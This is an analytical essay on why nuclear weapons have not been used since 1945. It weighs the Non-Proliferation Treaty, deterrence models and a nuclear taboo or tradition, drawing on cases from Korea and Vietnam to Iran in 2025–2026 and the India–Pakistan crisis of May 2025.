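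Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. It joined the NPT in December 1994 and sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Potter, who studied the decision, calls the treaty a secondary factor. Ukrainian leaders were more afraid of economic collapse and of separatism in Crimea, and they knew they would lose foreign money and technology if they kept the weapons. Still, Ukraine could not join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state, so keeping the weapons would have meant staying outside a system that almost every other government had accepted.

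Libya ratified the treaty in 1975 but broke it for years. It bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb. Inspectors did not discover these purchases. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 after years of sanctions, secret talks with Britain and the United States, and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. The IAEA then verified that the programme had ended.

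Inspectors detected cheating in North Korea. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but delayed inspections until 1992, when laboratory samples indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It threatened to leave the treaty, froze its reactor under a 1994 agreement with the United States, and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. It first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had more than ten years' warning from the safeguards but found no way to stop the program that they were willing to risk.

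Membership cannot explain why Libya stopped and North Korea did not, because both had joined and both had cheated. Pressure and domestic interests explain more in all four countries. But all four had weapons or a serious programme, and a treaty that works well should mainly affect states that never get that far. Lawrence Scheinman, whom Potter quotes, found that some factor other than the treaty could explain virtually every national decision, yet he called the NPT "a necessary but not sufficient condition for nonproliferation". The evidence does not show that the treaty was necessary, but it supports the weaker claim that the treaty strengthened other causes by giving allies something definite to demand and states that had given up the bomb a way to prove it.

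### Iran and the failed conference of 2026

Iran has been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. It built enrichment facilities in secret, which became public in 2002, and IAEA reports from 2003 onwards described much of the programme in detail. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran then exceeded the limits.

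On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. In July Iran suspended cooperation and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but at the end of 2025 they had still not entered the bombed enrichment plants or verified where the uranium was. In early 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

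Defenders of the treaty can say that its safeguards worked, since inspectors measured Iran's stockpile until the bombing and the board reported the breach. But two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the NPT, then enforced the rules by bombing Iran without the Security Council's authority. The attacks may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but they also ended the inspections that would have shown whether Iran was building one. Other governments may conclude that accepting inspectors doesn't protect them from attack.

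The dispute dominated the NPT's eleventh review conference, held in New York in spring 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on the eight-page text and did not put it forward for adoption.

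The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over the Ukrainian nuclear power station its troops occupied. Before the 2026 draft failed, negotiators dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The five nuclear-weapon states also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Kimball (2026) argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting its Article VI obligations.

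Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Similar warnings have been wrong before. The 1980 conference also ended without agreement, and two years later American intelligence agencies judged that the non-proliferation system was in trouble. But the treaty gained dozens of members over the next fifteen years. Conference documents are not binding, and no state left the treaty over the failed conferences of 2015 and 2022.

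Events outside the conference hall are more worrying. On Kaplow's theory, members comply because they expect others to, so doubts about Iran could make its neighbours less willing to comply, even without proof that it has a weapon. Ukraine's experience may have a similar effect. Ukraine disarmed in 1994 in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia has since invaded it twice. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences (2023) warned that vulnerable states might now seek nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed protectors to avoid Ukraine's fate. If several sought weapons, the treaty's good record would no longer give others a reason to comply.

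### Whether fewer nuclear states means less danger of use

Even if the NPT prevented many new arsenals, it helped to prevent nuclear war only if those arsenals would have made it more likely. Suppose the treaty kept six states from arming, and that each would have had a 0.1 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon in any year. The chance that at least one of them would have used one over forty years is about 21 per cent. The treaty would then deserve real credit for the fact that nuclear weapons were not used. But the 0.1 per cent is invented, and some scholars think that new arsenals can make war less likely.

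Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, made that case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that conventional wars often begin because leaders expect to win with few losses, and that no leader can expect this against an enemy with even a few nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. Because this is easy to see, he expected small, poor or radical states to behave cautiously too, as China did after 1964 despite Mao's rhetoric and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution. He thought a slow spread of nuclear weapons was better than either a rapid one or none.

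Scott Sagan answered Kenneth Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book they published together in 1995. Sagan argued that Waltz treated each state as a single sensible person, when nuclear weapons are in the hands of military organisations with their own habits and interests. Officers tend to think war is inevitable and may favour striking a rival before its arsenal is ready, as some American commanders did in the early 1950s. Military organisations may also leave weapons where a surprise attack could destroy them, and they make mistakes. A new nuclear state may have less money for safety devices and weaker civilian control over its generals.

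Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan later disagreed about the Kargil war. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops in disguise crossed the line dividing Kashmir and seized mountain posts near Kargil. About a thousand soldiers died before Pakistan withdrew. Waltz argued that the fighting stayed small because both sides had the bomb. Sagan argued that having the bomb encouraged a few generals to start the fight, since they expected it to protect them from a full Indian response. Both readings fit the facts. Nuclear weapons may make small attacks more tempting and large wars less so, and one war that ended without nuclear use cannot show which effect is greater.

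More arsenals also mean more pairs of nuclear-armed states that have to stay at peace. Nine such states form 36 pairs, and twenty-five would form 300. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, so the danger would not rise in proportion, but deterrence would have to hold in every pair that did. Waltz's argument is persuasive about deliberate attacks by leaders who control their forces, but much less persuasive about accidents or officers who act without orders. Every additional arsenal creates new opportunities for both.

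## How far deterrence explains the record

The usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence, the fear of retaliation. Tannenwald (2007), in *Explaining non-use*, calls it the dominant explanation but argues against it. If deterrence is the right explanation, a good part of the record can be explained without law, because two states that can each destroy the other even after being struck have no reason to strike first.

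### A model with two states

Suppose states A and B can each wait or strike, and each would have enough weapons left after an attack to destroy the other. In each cell of the table, the first number is the result for A and the second is for B. The numbers are invented, with 0 standing for peace and −100 for destruction. Striking first helps slightly because it destroys some of the enemy's missiles before they can be fired.

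| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −90 |
| **A strikes** | −90, −100 | −95, −95 |

If A expects B to wait, A gets 0 by waiting and −90 by attacking, so A waits too. B reasons the same way, so peace holds even if the two governments hate each other.

If A's leader believes that war is certain, only the right-hand column matters, and A strikes because −95 is better than −100. If *p* is the chance that B will strike, the average payoff is −100*p* for waiting and −90(1 − *p*) − 95*p* for striking. Striking is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above about 95 per cent.

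The result is much less reassuring if missiles are vulnerable. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy most of the enemy's arsenal, so that the attacker's payoff falls only to −20, or to −60 if both sides fire at once. A leader who puts the chance of attack above one in three should then strike first. If A could destroy all of B's weapons, B could not retaliate, so A would attack whenever it saw something to gain.

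*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university course notes, measures this danger by multiplying the two sides' penalties for waiting to strike second. In the table each penalty is 10, which gives 100. If both arsenals are vulnerable, each penalty is 80, which gives 6,400. Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could fight because A fears an attack, B knows that A might strike out of fear, and A knows that B knows it.

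The model also makes nuclear threats puzzling. If using the weapons would be suicidal, a leader cannot credibly threaten to use them to win a dispute, yet leaders do make such threats. Schelling argued that they threaten to create a risk of disaster, and compared them to two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by dancing near the edge. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, add that leaders keep the power to choose throughout a crisis, and that anger, humiliation or fear may lead them to choose disaster. This makes threats more believable and deterrence less reliable.

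### Three classes of conflict

Retaliation can deter an attack only if somebody is able and willing to retaliate. This divides the record since 1945 into three classes.

| Opponent of the nuclear-armed state | What deterrence predicts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another nuclear-armed state | Restraint, if both arsenals could survive a first strike | The United States and the Soviet Union; India and Pakistan |
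| An ally of a nuclear-armed state | Restraint, but less surely | The Soviet Union and West Germany; North Korea and South Korea |
| A state with no nuclear protection | No restraint | Britain and Argentina in 1982; the United States and Japan in August 1945 |

Deterrence is less certain when a state is protecting an ally, because it would have to risk its own cities. In the early 1960s French President Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and France built its own bomb. The United States tried to settle such doubts by stationing troops in Europe, where a Soviet attack would have killed Americans from the start.

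Deterrence theory has trouble explaining why nuclear-armed states have not used nuclear weapons against states without nuclear protection. Fear of nuclear retaliation would not stop such an attack, though the theory does not predict that one will happen. Still, if that fear were the whole explanation, one would expect at least a few nuclear attacks on such states in the eighty-one years since Nagasaki, and there have been none. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan for almost ten years and left in 1989 without winning or using nuclear weapons. The United States likewise used no nuclear weapons in its wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf.

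### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years, no country could have answered an American nuclear attack with one of its own. Some Americans wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. According to The India Forum (2025), the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, persistently advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Harry Truman sent bombers to Britain. They were the same type that had attacked Hiroshima, but they carried no nuclear weapons.

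The course notes classify the US nuclear monopoly as stable because striking second put neither side at a disadvantage. That explains why neither side had to hurry to strike, but not why the United States let the monopoly end.

Part of the answer is military. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and planners doubted that these could defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe in response, which was a form of deterrence by conventional forces. The former UN official Ramesh Thakur points out that the Soviet Union extended its control over eastern and central Europe in these years (Thakur (2025), in *The Myths Behind the Romantic Faith in the Bomb*). The monopoly evidently gave Washington less power than readers might infer from the table.

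### The Ussuri clashes of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri river. Mao Zedong wanted to discourage Soviet aggression by showing that China would fight. Nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on his decision, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), a study for the American research organisation CNA.

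The two armies fought on the island again on 15 March, and Soviet radio began warning Chinese listeners about nuclear rockets, but Beijing took little notice. In August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers near the border with Kazakhstan. Five days later a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations. Then the director of the CIA told journalists that the Soviet Union had been asking foreign governments such questions.

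This convinced the Chinese leaders that the danger was real. They ordered people to dig air-raid shelters, and in September they agreed to talks, which Gerson considers a rare success for nuclear threats. But they then began to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. By mid-October Mao and other leaders had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time Gerson knows of that it has done so.

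China did not have the secure arsenal that the model requires. The CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all of them vulnerable, and Mao had said a few months earlier that China could not be counted as a nuclear country. The Soviet Union might have been able to disarm China. State Department analysts doubted that Moscow would try, because it could not be sure of destroying every weapon and might end up in a long war. China's leaders were counting on the danger of a long war, and threatened to answer even a nuclear attack with a "people's war" on the ground.

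A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that President Richard Nixon had stopped a Soviet nuclear attack on China in 1969 by threatening to strike more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson found nothing in the archives to support this, and Nixon's officials had decided to stay neutral. It is still unclear whether Soviet leaders seriously meant to attack, so there may have been no strike for deterrence to prevent. If deterrence did prevent one, China's enormous army probably contributed more than its few missiles.

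Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) warns more generally that theories drawn from the American–Soviet rivalry have limited application to unequal rivals.

### Kargil and the four days of May 2025

India and Pakistan fit the model better. During the Kargil war of 1999, India took heavy casualties recapturing the mountain posts by frontal attack. It kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir, although crossing it would have made the fighting easier. Deterrence predicts this sort of caution. It is harder to tell whether either government came near to using nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* finds that neither country has sent a nuclear signal truly meant to show preparation for use in any crisis between them. Both keep their weapons at low readiness and would have to take several visible steps before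 using them.

The conflict of May 2025 went further. After gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site in Indian-administered Kashmir, India attacked nine places in Pakistan and Pakistani-held territory on 7 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the fighting. On the first night India avoided Pakistani military targets, including air defences, and this restraint may have contributed to its apparent loss of several aircraft. Two nights of drone attacks followed. On the night of 9 May India struck air bases across Pakistan, including one close enough to Islamabad to wake people there, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles.

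The next morning Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said none was scheduled. The two armies agreed a ceasefire that afternoon, after American diplomats had spent the night on the telephone. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died. Clary judges that the crisis involved less open nuclear signalling than many earlier ones.

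For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries. She concludes that both sides were bolder with conventional weapons because they saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control the fighting. Scholars call this effect the stability-instability paradox, and Sagan blamed it for the Kargil war.

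India and Pakistan may disagree about how far they can safely go. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called strikes of this kind the "new normal". Pakistan says its response denied India the freedom to carry out such strikes. A Pakistani commentary published by the London think tank BASIC credits the outcome to outside mediation and the losses Pakistan quickly inflicted. The two countries' doctrines also differ. India has declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first, while the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* describes Pakistan's doctrine as meant to deter threats at every level of fighting. If each government believes it won in 2025, both may go further next time.

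Neither side used nuclear weapons in these two conflicts, as deterrence predicts, but the conflicts were a fairly weak test of that prediction. Neither side faced conquest, and no public evidence shows that a leader wanted to use the weapons and drew back. Thakur raises the same doubt about the Cold War, saying there is no evidence that either bloc ever intended to attack the other. That is not conclusive, because the weapons may be why nobody formed the intention.

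### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Ukraine had no nuclear weapons when Russia invaded in February 2022, and no treaty obliged anyone to defend it. But three nuclear-armed states were sending it weapons, and Russia had to guess how they would respond if it used a nuclear weapon there.

The danger seemed greatest in the autumn of 2022, when Ukrainian forces had broken through near Kharkiv and were threatening to trap Russian troops at Kherson, on the west bank of the Dnipro. On 21 September President Putin said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory, and that he was not bluffing. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, so his threat seemed to cover land that Ukraine was fighting to recover. American intelligence learned that senior Russian officers had discussed when they might use a tactical nuclear weapon (a shorter-range weapon meant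 for the battlefield). The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that one American assessment put the chance of use as high as 50 per cent. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk. However, officials said in 2022 that they saw no sign of Russia preparing its weapons for use.

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, publicly warned Russia of "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and said Washington had been more specific in private. The government has never published what it threatened. David Petraeus, a retired general, guessed that the United States and its allies would destroy Russia's forces in Ukraine and sink its Black Sea fleet with conventional weapons. In November William Burns, the CIA director, met the head of Russian foreign intelligence in Ankara to repeat the warning.

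China and India, whose trade Russia badly needed, also spoke against using nuclear weapons. India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart in late October that neither side should resort to them. On 4 November, at a meeting with the German chancellor in Beijing, Xi Jinping called on countries to oppose the use of nuclear weapons or threats to use them. Neither government publicly threatened to punish Russia.

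By then Putin had said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. In November the Russian army withdrew from Kherson across the Dnipro, and the disaster American officials had feared most did not happen.

Russia's reasons for holding back are unknown because no records of its deliberations are public. Putin may have feared the American response or the loss of Chinese and Indian support. He may have seen no target that justified a nuclear strike, or he may have been bluffing to slow the supply of Western weapons. Western officials tend to credit their own warnings and the messages from Beijing and Delhi. They may be right, but they have an interest in thinking so. The orderly retreat complicates all these explanations because it removed the emergency before anyone could see what Putin would do in it.

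The American warnings were deterrence in the ordinary sense, though the threatened response was probably conventional. Fear of losing trading partners is harder to classify. If every unwelcome consequence counts as deterrence, then deterrence can explain almost any act of restraint, including restraint that actually comes from a norm or a law. In the 1994 memorandum that accompanied Ukraine's disarmament, Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. That promise did not stop Putin from making threats, and there is no public evidence that it affected his decision.

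### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Critics argue that deterrence has a poor record because enemies have repeatedly attacked nuclear-armed states. China ambushed Soviet troops on Zhenbao Island in 1969. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel was already thought to have the bomb. Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024.

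Defenders can correctly reply that deterrence need only prevent nuclear use to explain non-use, and none of these attacks led to nuclear use. But Egypt, Syria and Argentina had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and their leaders still expected, correctly, that their enemies would not use theirs. Something other than the fear of nuclear retaliation must have made that expectation reasonable. In 1973 it may have been Soviet support for the Arab states or the limited aims of the attack, but Argentina had no such patron.

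### When the weapons are not much use

A simpler explanation is that nuclear weapons would often have achieved little, partly because armies spread out. If a force has 100 vehicles scattered over 50 square kilometres, a small nuclear weapon that wrecks everything within 600 metres covers just over one square kilometre and destroys about two vehicles on average. Destroying the whole force would take more than forty such weapons, and the attacker's own troops might then have to advance through the wreckage and fallout. Guerrillas are even worse targets. In the Falklands, Britain wanted to recover the islands and their inhabitants, and a nuclear attack would hardly have helped.

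Accurate conventional weapons have strengthened this argument. In May 2025 India damaged Pakistani runways and hangars with cruise missiles and other conventional weapons, without any of the political consequences of a nuclear attack.

The argument that nuclear weapons have little military value fails where targets are large and concentrated. A port, an air base or an army waiting to cross a river can be worth a nuclear weapon in purely military terms, and so can a city if the aim is to terrify a government into surrender. Low military value can explain many of the cases that deterrence does not, probably including Argentina, but commanders who wanted a suitable target could usually have found one. Thakur thinks the political damage from attacking a non-nuclear country would outweigh any gain. That damage depends on how other people regard the weapons, so this is not a military argument.

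### What is left for law to do

Where two states have secure nuclear arsenals, a law against nuclear attack may be unnecessary, because a leader who will not accept the destruction of his own country already has a reason not to attack. Judged by whether another cause would have been enough, law gets little credit for the absence of a deliberate nuclear attack between the superpowers once both had such arsenals.

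Law can help more where deterrence is fragile. In the model, suppose inspections or a hotline lower a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 40 to 20 per cent. If missiles are secure, he waits at either estimate, but if they are vulnerable, he strikes at 40 per cent and waits at 20, because the threshold for striking is one in three. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argued that a country can cooperate with an enemy against surprise attack while keeping a strong military policy, and can even improve its own position by doing so. Treaties that limit the right weapons can help in the same way.

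A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan fits this reasoning closely. It bars each country from attacking the other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these every January. In May 2025 rumours spread that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. The Indian Air Force denied it, and Clary found almost no evidence for the claim. A real attack on Pakistan's arsenal might have made its leaders afraid of losing their weapons, and under the model, deterrence becomes dangerous when leaders have that fear. The agreement gave India a reason to avoid such targets, but so did fear of the Pakistani response, and no public record shows which mattered more. The two countries arranged the ceasefire through an established hotline between their military headquarters, which McClafferty counts among the measures that help them contain crises.

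Law is part of how nuclear-armed states deter attacks on their allies. The United States promised in treaties to defend West Germany and South Korea, so Moscow and Pyongyang could expect to fight the United States if they attacked either country. But these treaties do not limit weapons, so they are not arms control law. If they prevented a nuclear attack on an American ally, they did so by making retaliation more likely.

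## How far a norm against use explains the record, and what law added to it

Egypt, Syria and Argentina attacked nuclear-armed states and correctly expected no nuclear reply. The political scientist T. V. Paul studied such calculations in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (1995). One explanation for them is a norm against using nuclear weapons, a standard of behaviour that people expect of themselves and one another. Unlike fear of nuclear retaliation, a norm can restrain a government whose enemy has no nuclear weapons. It can also develop without a treaty, before any law forbids the act, so evidence of a norm is not enough to show that law had an effect.

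### A taboo, a tradition or a convention

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, defines the taboo as a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, whatever the military advantage. She argues that nobody can explain the record of non-use without this belief, but she does not claim that it explains most of the record. The taboo can restrain both leaders who hold it and leaders who don't, because the latter still have to take into account the anger of people who do.

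Paul makes a weaker claim in his later book, *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, attributing restraint partly to an informal norm that has developed since 1945. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarises the argument as saying that governments hold back because everyone knows how terrible the effects would be, and they would lose their reputations if they caused them.

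A tradition of non-use and a strict taboo can lead to different decisions when the stakes are high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear strike would bring a military gain worth 40 and a loss of reputation worth 30. A leader who follows the tradition would strike because the gain is larger, while a leader who holds the taboo would rule out the strike without comparing the two.

Private records might show officials weighing precedent and allied opinion, as a tradition predicts, or dismissing nuclear use as wrong before weighing anything, as a taboo predicts. The chance to use a nuclear weapon secretly would be another test, because a leader with no reputation to protect would be restrained only by his own belief that it was wrong. A first violation would reveal more. Scott Sagan, who prefers to speak of a tradition, argues that a single breach can disrupt one, while a taboo is more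 robust. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, replies that the norm against nuclear use might survive a breach, though she concedes that it is more fragile than the incest taboo. A strict taboo would forbid even preparing for nuclear use, so the decades of military planning by nuclear-armed states count against it.

Schelling explained non-use as a convention, a rule that people follow because they expect others to, as drivers keep to one side of the road. Enemies can settle on "no nuclear weapons" without negotiating, because everyone can tell when someone has broken the rule. A rule that allowed small bombs, or bombs at sea, would leave them arguing over how small or how far out to sea. On this account, each year without nuclear use strengthens the convention, because governments have more reason to expect restraint and the first breach would be more conspicuous. President Lyndon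 Johnson relied on the same idea in September 1964, when he said that "for 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another". *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, a reprint of his 2005 lecture, ranks preserving this tradition as just as important as extending the NPT.

### Korea under two presidents

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and in November a large Chinese force entered the war and threatened to destroy the American-led army. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the year before but had little ability to strike the United States. The field commander, General Douglas MacArthur, wanted to use nuclear weapons and carry the war into China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected on military grounds. The United States had few bombs and might need them in Europe, Korea seemed to offer few good targets, and a disappointing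 result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

Other officials worried about opinion abroad. In November 1950 one at the State Department warned that an atomic attack would cause far more outrage than a conventional attack with identical results, because people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". At the end of that month President Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under active consideration and, when asked, said he would not need authority from the United Nations. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge him not to use it. American diplomats also reported complaints from Asian and other officials that the United States would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

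Truman himself objected to using nuclear weapons. Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official, recalled that the air force could not break a dam on the Yalu river with its largest conventional bomb and reported that only a nuclear weapon would do it. Truman refused. He later wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. These recollections date from after the war, when both men had reason to present themselves as humane. They do not fit easily with a decision made in April 1951, when MacArthur's successor, Matthew Ridgway, received authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

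The records of President Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council are better evidence, because they show him and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complaining in private about the norm. In February 1953 Dulles spoke of "this moral problem" and wanted to break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. In March Eisenhower agreed that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". He suggested the area around Kaesong as a target. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use the bomb given the state of world opinion.

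Neither man had anything to gain by inventing this obstacle, so it must have been real to them. It is much less clear that the obstacle would have stopped them. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the armistice talks collapsed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, but Eisenhower maintained in his memoirs that he would otherwise have gone ahead. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented a casual decision and allowed time for the war to end in another way, which is about as much as the documents support.

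Tannenwald also suggests that the norm influenced the military objections. Officers tended to find suitable targets if they favoured nuclear use and none if they opposed it. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University reported many large targets but found that almost no troops had trained for nuclear fighting. Tannenwald attributes some of this lack of training to Truman's earlier reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. She may be right, but if poor training counts as evidence of a taboo, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against one.

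### Indochina in 1954

In the spring of 1954 Vietnamese communist forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. A Pentagon study group concluded that three tactical atomic weapons could destroy the besieging force. In April an aide to Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, brought the idea to the State Department. Douglas MacArthur II, an official there, objected that any approach to the French about it would leak and cause an outcry in allied parliaments. U.S. Army staff objected on military grounds, advising that atomic weapons would not reduce the number of ground troops needed to win in Indochina. Officials also feared that intervention of any kind might bring China into the war.

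Accounts of what the most senior people said are less reliable. The French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, later claimed that Dulles had offered him two atomic bombs, which Dulles denied. The historian Stephen Ambrose reported that Eisenhower told an aide they could not use "those awful things" against Asians twice in ten years. Ambrose cited an interview with Eisenhower, but an official at the Eisenhower presidential library has since questioned how many such interviews took place. The garrison at Dien Bien Phu surrendered in May. General James Gavin, an army advocate of tactical nuclear weapons, believed that readiness to use them could have settled both Korea and Dien Bien Phu quickly.

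### Vietnam

The United States' restraint in the Vietnam War is harder to explain without norms, because it lost the war with thousands of nuclear weapons unused. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that ports, bridges, railways and airfields would have been suitable targets. He said that fear of nuclear retaliation by the Soviet Union or China had played very little part in that restraint.

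Fear of a wider war played a larger part. Civilian leaders thought that nuclear attacks on North Vietnam might bring in China, as the advance towards its border had in Korea. The Joint Chiefs thought this less likely and advised in March 1964 that, if China did attack, nuclear weapons would have a far greater chance of stopping it than conventional ones. George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote to Johnson in February 1965 that nuclear use against China would bring almost irresistible pressure for Soviet involvement. He added that it would expose the United States to the charge of using such weapons only on people who were not white.

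Some of the resistance went beyond any calculation of this sort. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, described several imaginary weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles at the enemy, so the target would suffer only conventional damage. In another, the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners rejected them all. Cohen concluded that setting off a nuclear explosive in anger was itself forbidden, whatever its effects or location. That is close to a taboo in the strict sense, though the account comes from Cohen, who was frustrated that nobody would adopt his ideas.

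Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first. At a conference in 1997 he insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use them, and that using them was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Tannenwald finds the claim about world opinion implausible, though she would benefit from believing him. A 1967 study for the government by a group of scientists, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, independently supports his military claim. It found no decisive military advantage in using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

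The army came closest to a serious plan in early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded a marine base at Khe Sanh. The American commander, William Westmoreland, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington closed the group down for fear of a leak, but rumours of the study still caused a public outcry.

Richard Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides drew up a plan called Duck Hook for a massive attack on North Vietnam. It may have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes, and a separate study examined using nuclear weapons against the railways from China. Two scientists the planners consulted opposed the nuclear part on military and moral grounds. Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after huge protests against the war that October. Tannenwald thinks he would probably have used tactical nuclear weapons if he could have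 kept it secret, as he did for a time with the bombing of Cambodia. If so, he fails the secrecy test for a taboo, and his restraint fits Paul's account at least as well as hers. But this is a guess, and Nixon liked to sound more reckless than he was. Kissinger also denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in a concrete crisis.

### The Gulf in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 with one of the largest armies in the world, and American planners feared heavy casualties, especially if Iraq used chemical weapons. When the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked about nuclear options that October, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." In December President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even against a chemical attack, but his government let Iraq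 believe that it might.

Tannenwald argues that the desert in the 1991 Gulf War suited small nuclear weapons, because they could have hit massed troops far from any city. But Powell writes in his memoirs that his staff studied the question for Cheney and found that it would take many such weapons to seriously damage a single dispersed armoured division. Bush also had ample conventional forces, so he gave up very little by ruling nuclear weapons out.

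In 1953 the president had wanted to destroy the taboo against using nuclear weapons, but by 1991 senior officials were defending it. The director of the CIA said publicly that breaking the taboo would seem so appalling that the government should not consider it. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." An army planner raised a concern about reputation, saying that the United States would lose the moral high ground if it used nuclear weapons. That loss might have split the coalition against Iraq.

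The belief may also have made other kinds of destruction easier to accept, because a rule that singles out one kind of weapon can draw attention away from the harm that others do. American forces dropped fuel-air explosives, which produce an enormous blast, and wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems. Many civilians later died of disease and lack of clean water.

### How often law appears

| War | Military value | Escalation | Reputation | Morality | Law |
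|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–52 | Few bombs and few clear targets | Fear of a third world war | Allied and Asian opinion | Truman, by his own later account | Not cited |
| Korea, 1953 | The Chiefs doubted its value inside Korea | A minor concern | Allied and world opinion | Dulles treated it as other people's objection | Not cited |
| Indochina, 1954 | No saving in ground troops | Fear of war with China | Outcry in allied parliaments | Eisenhower, on doubtful evidence | Not cited |
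| Vietnam, 1961–68 | No decisive advantage | Fear of war with China | The charge of racism | McNamara and Rusk | Not cited |
| Vietnam, 1969–72 | Doubts from the scientists consulted | Little sign of it | Protest at home and abroad | The same scientists | Not cited |
| Gulf, 1990–91 | Conventional forces were enough | Little sign of it | Unity of the coalition | Sununu and others | Not cited |

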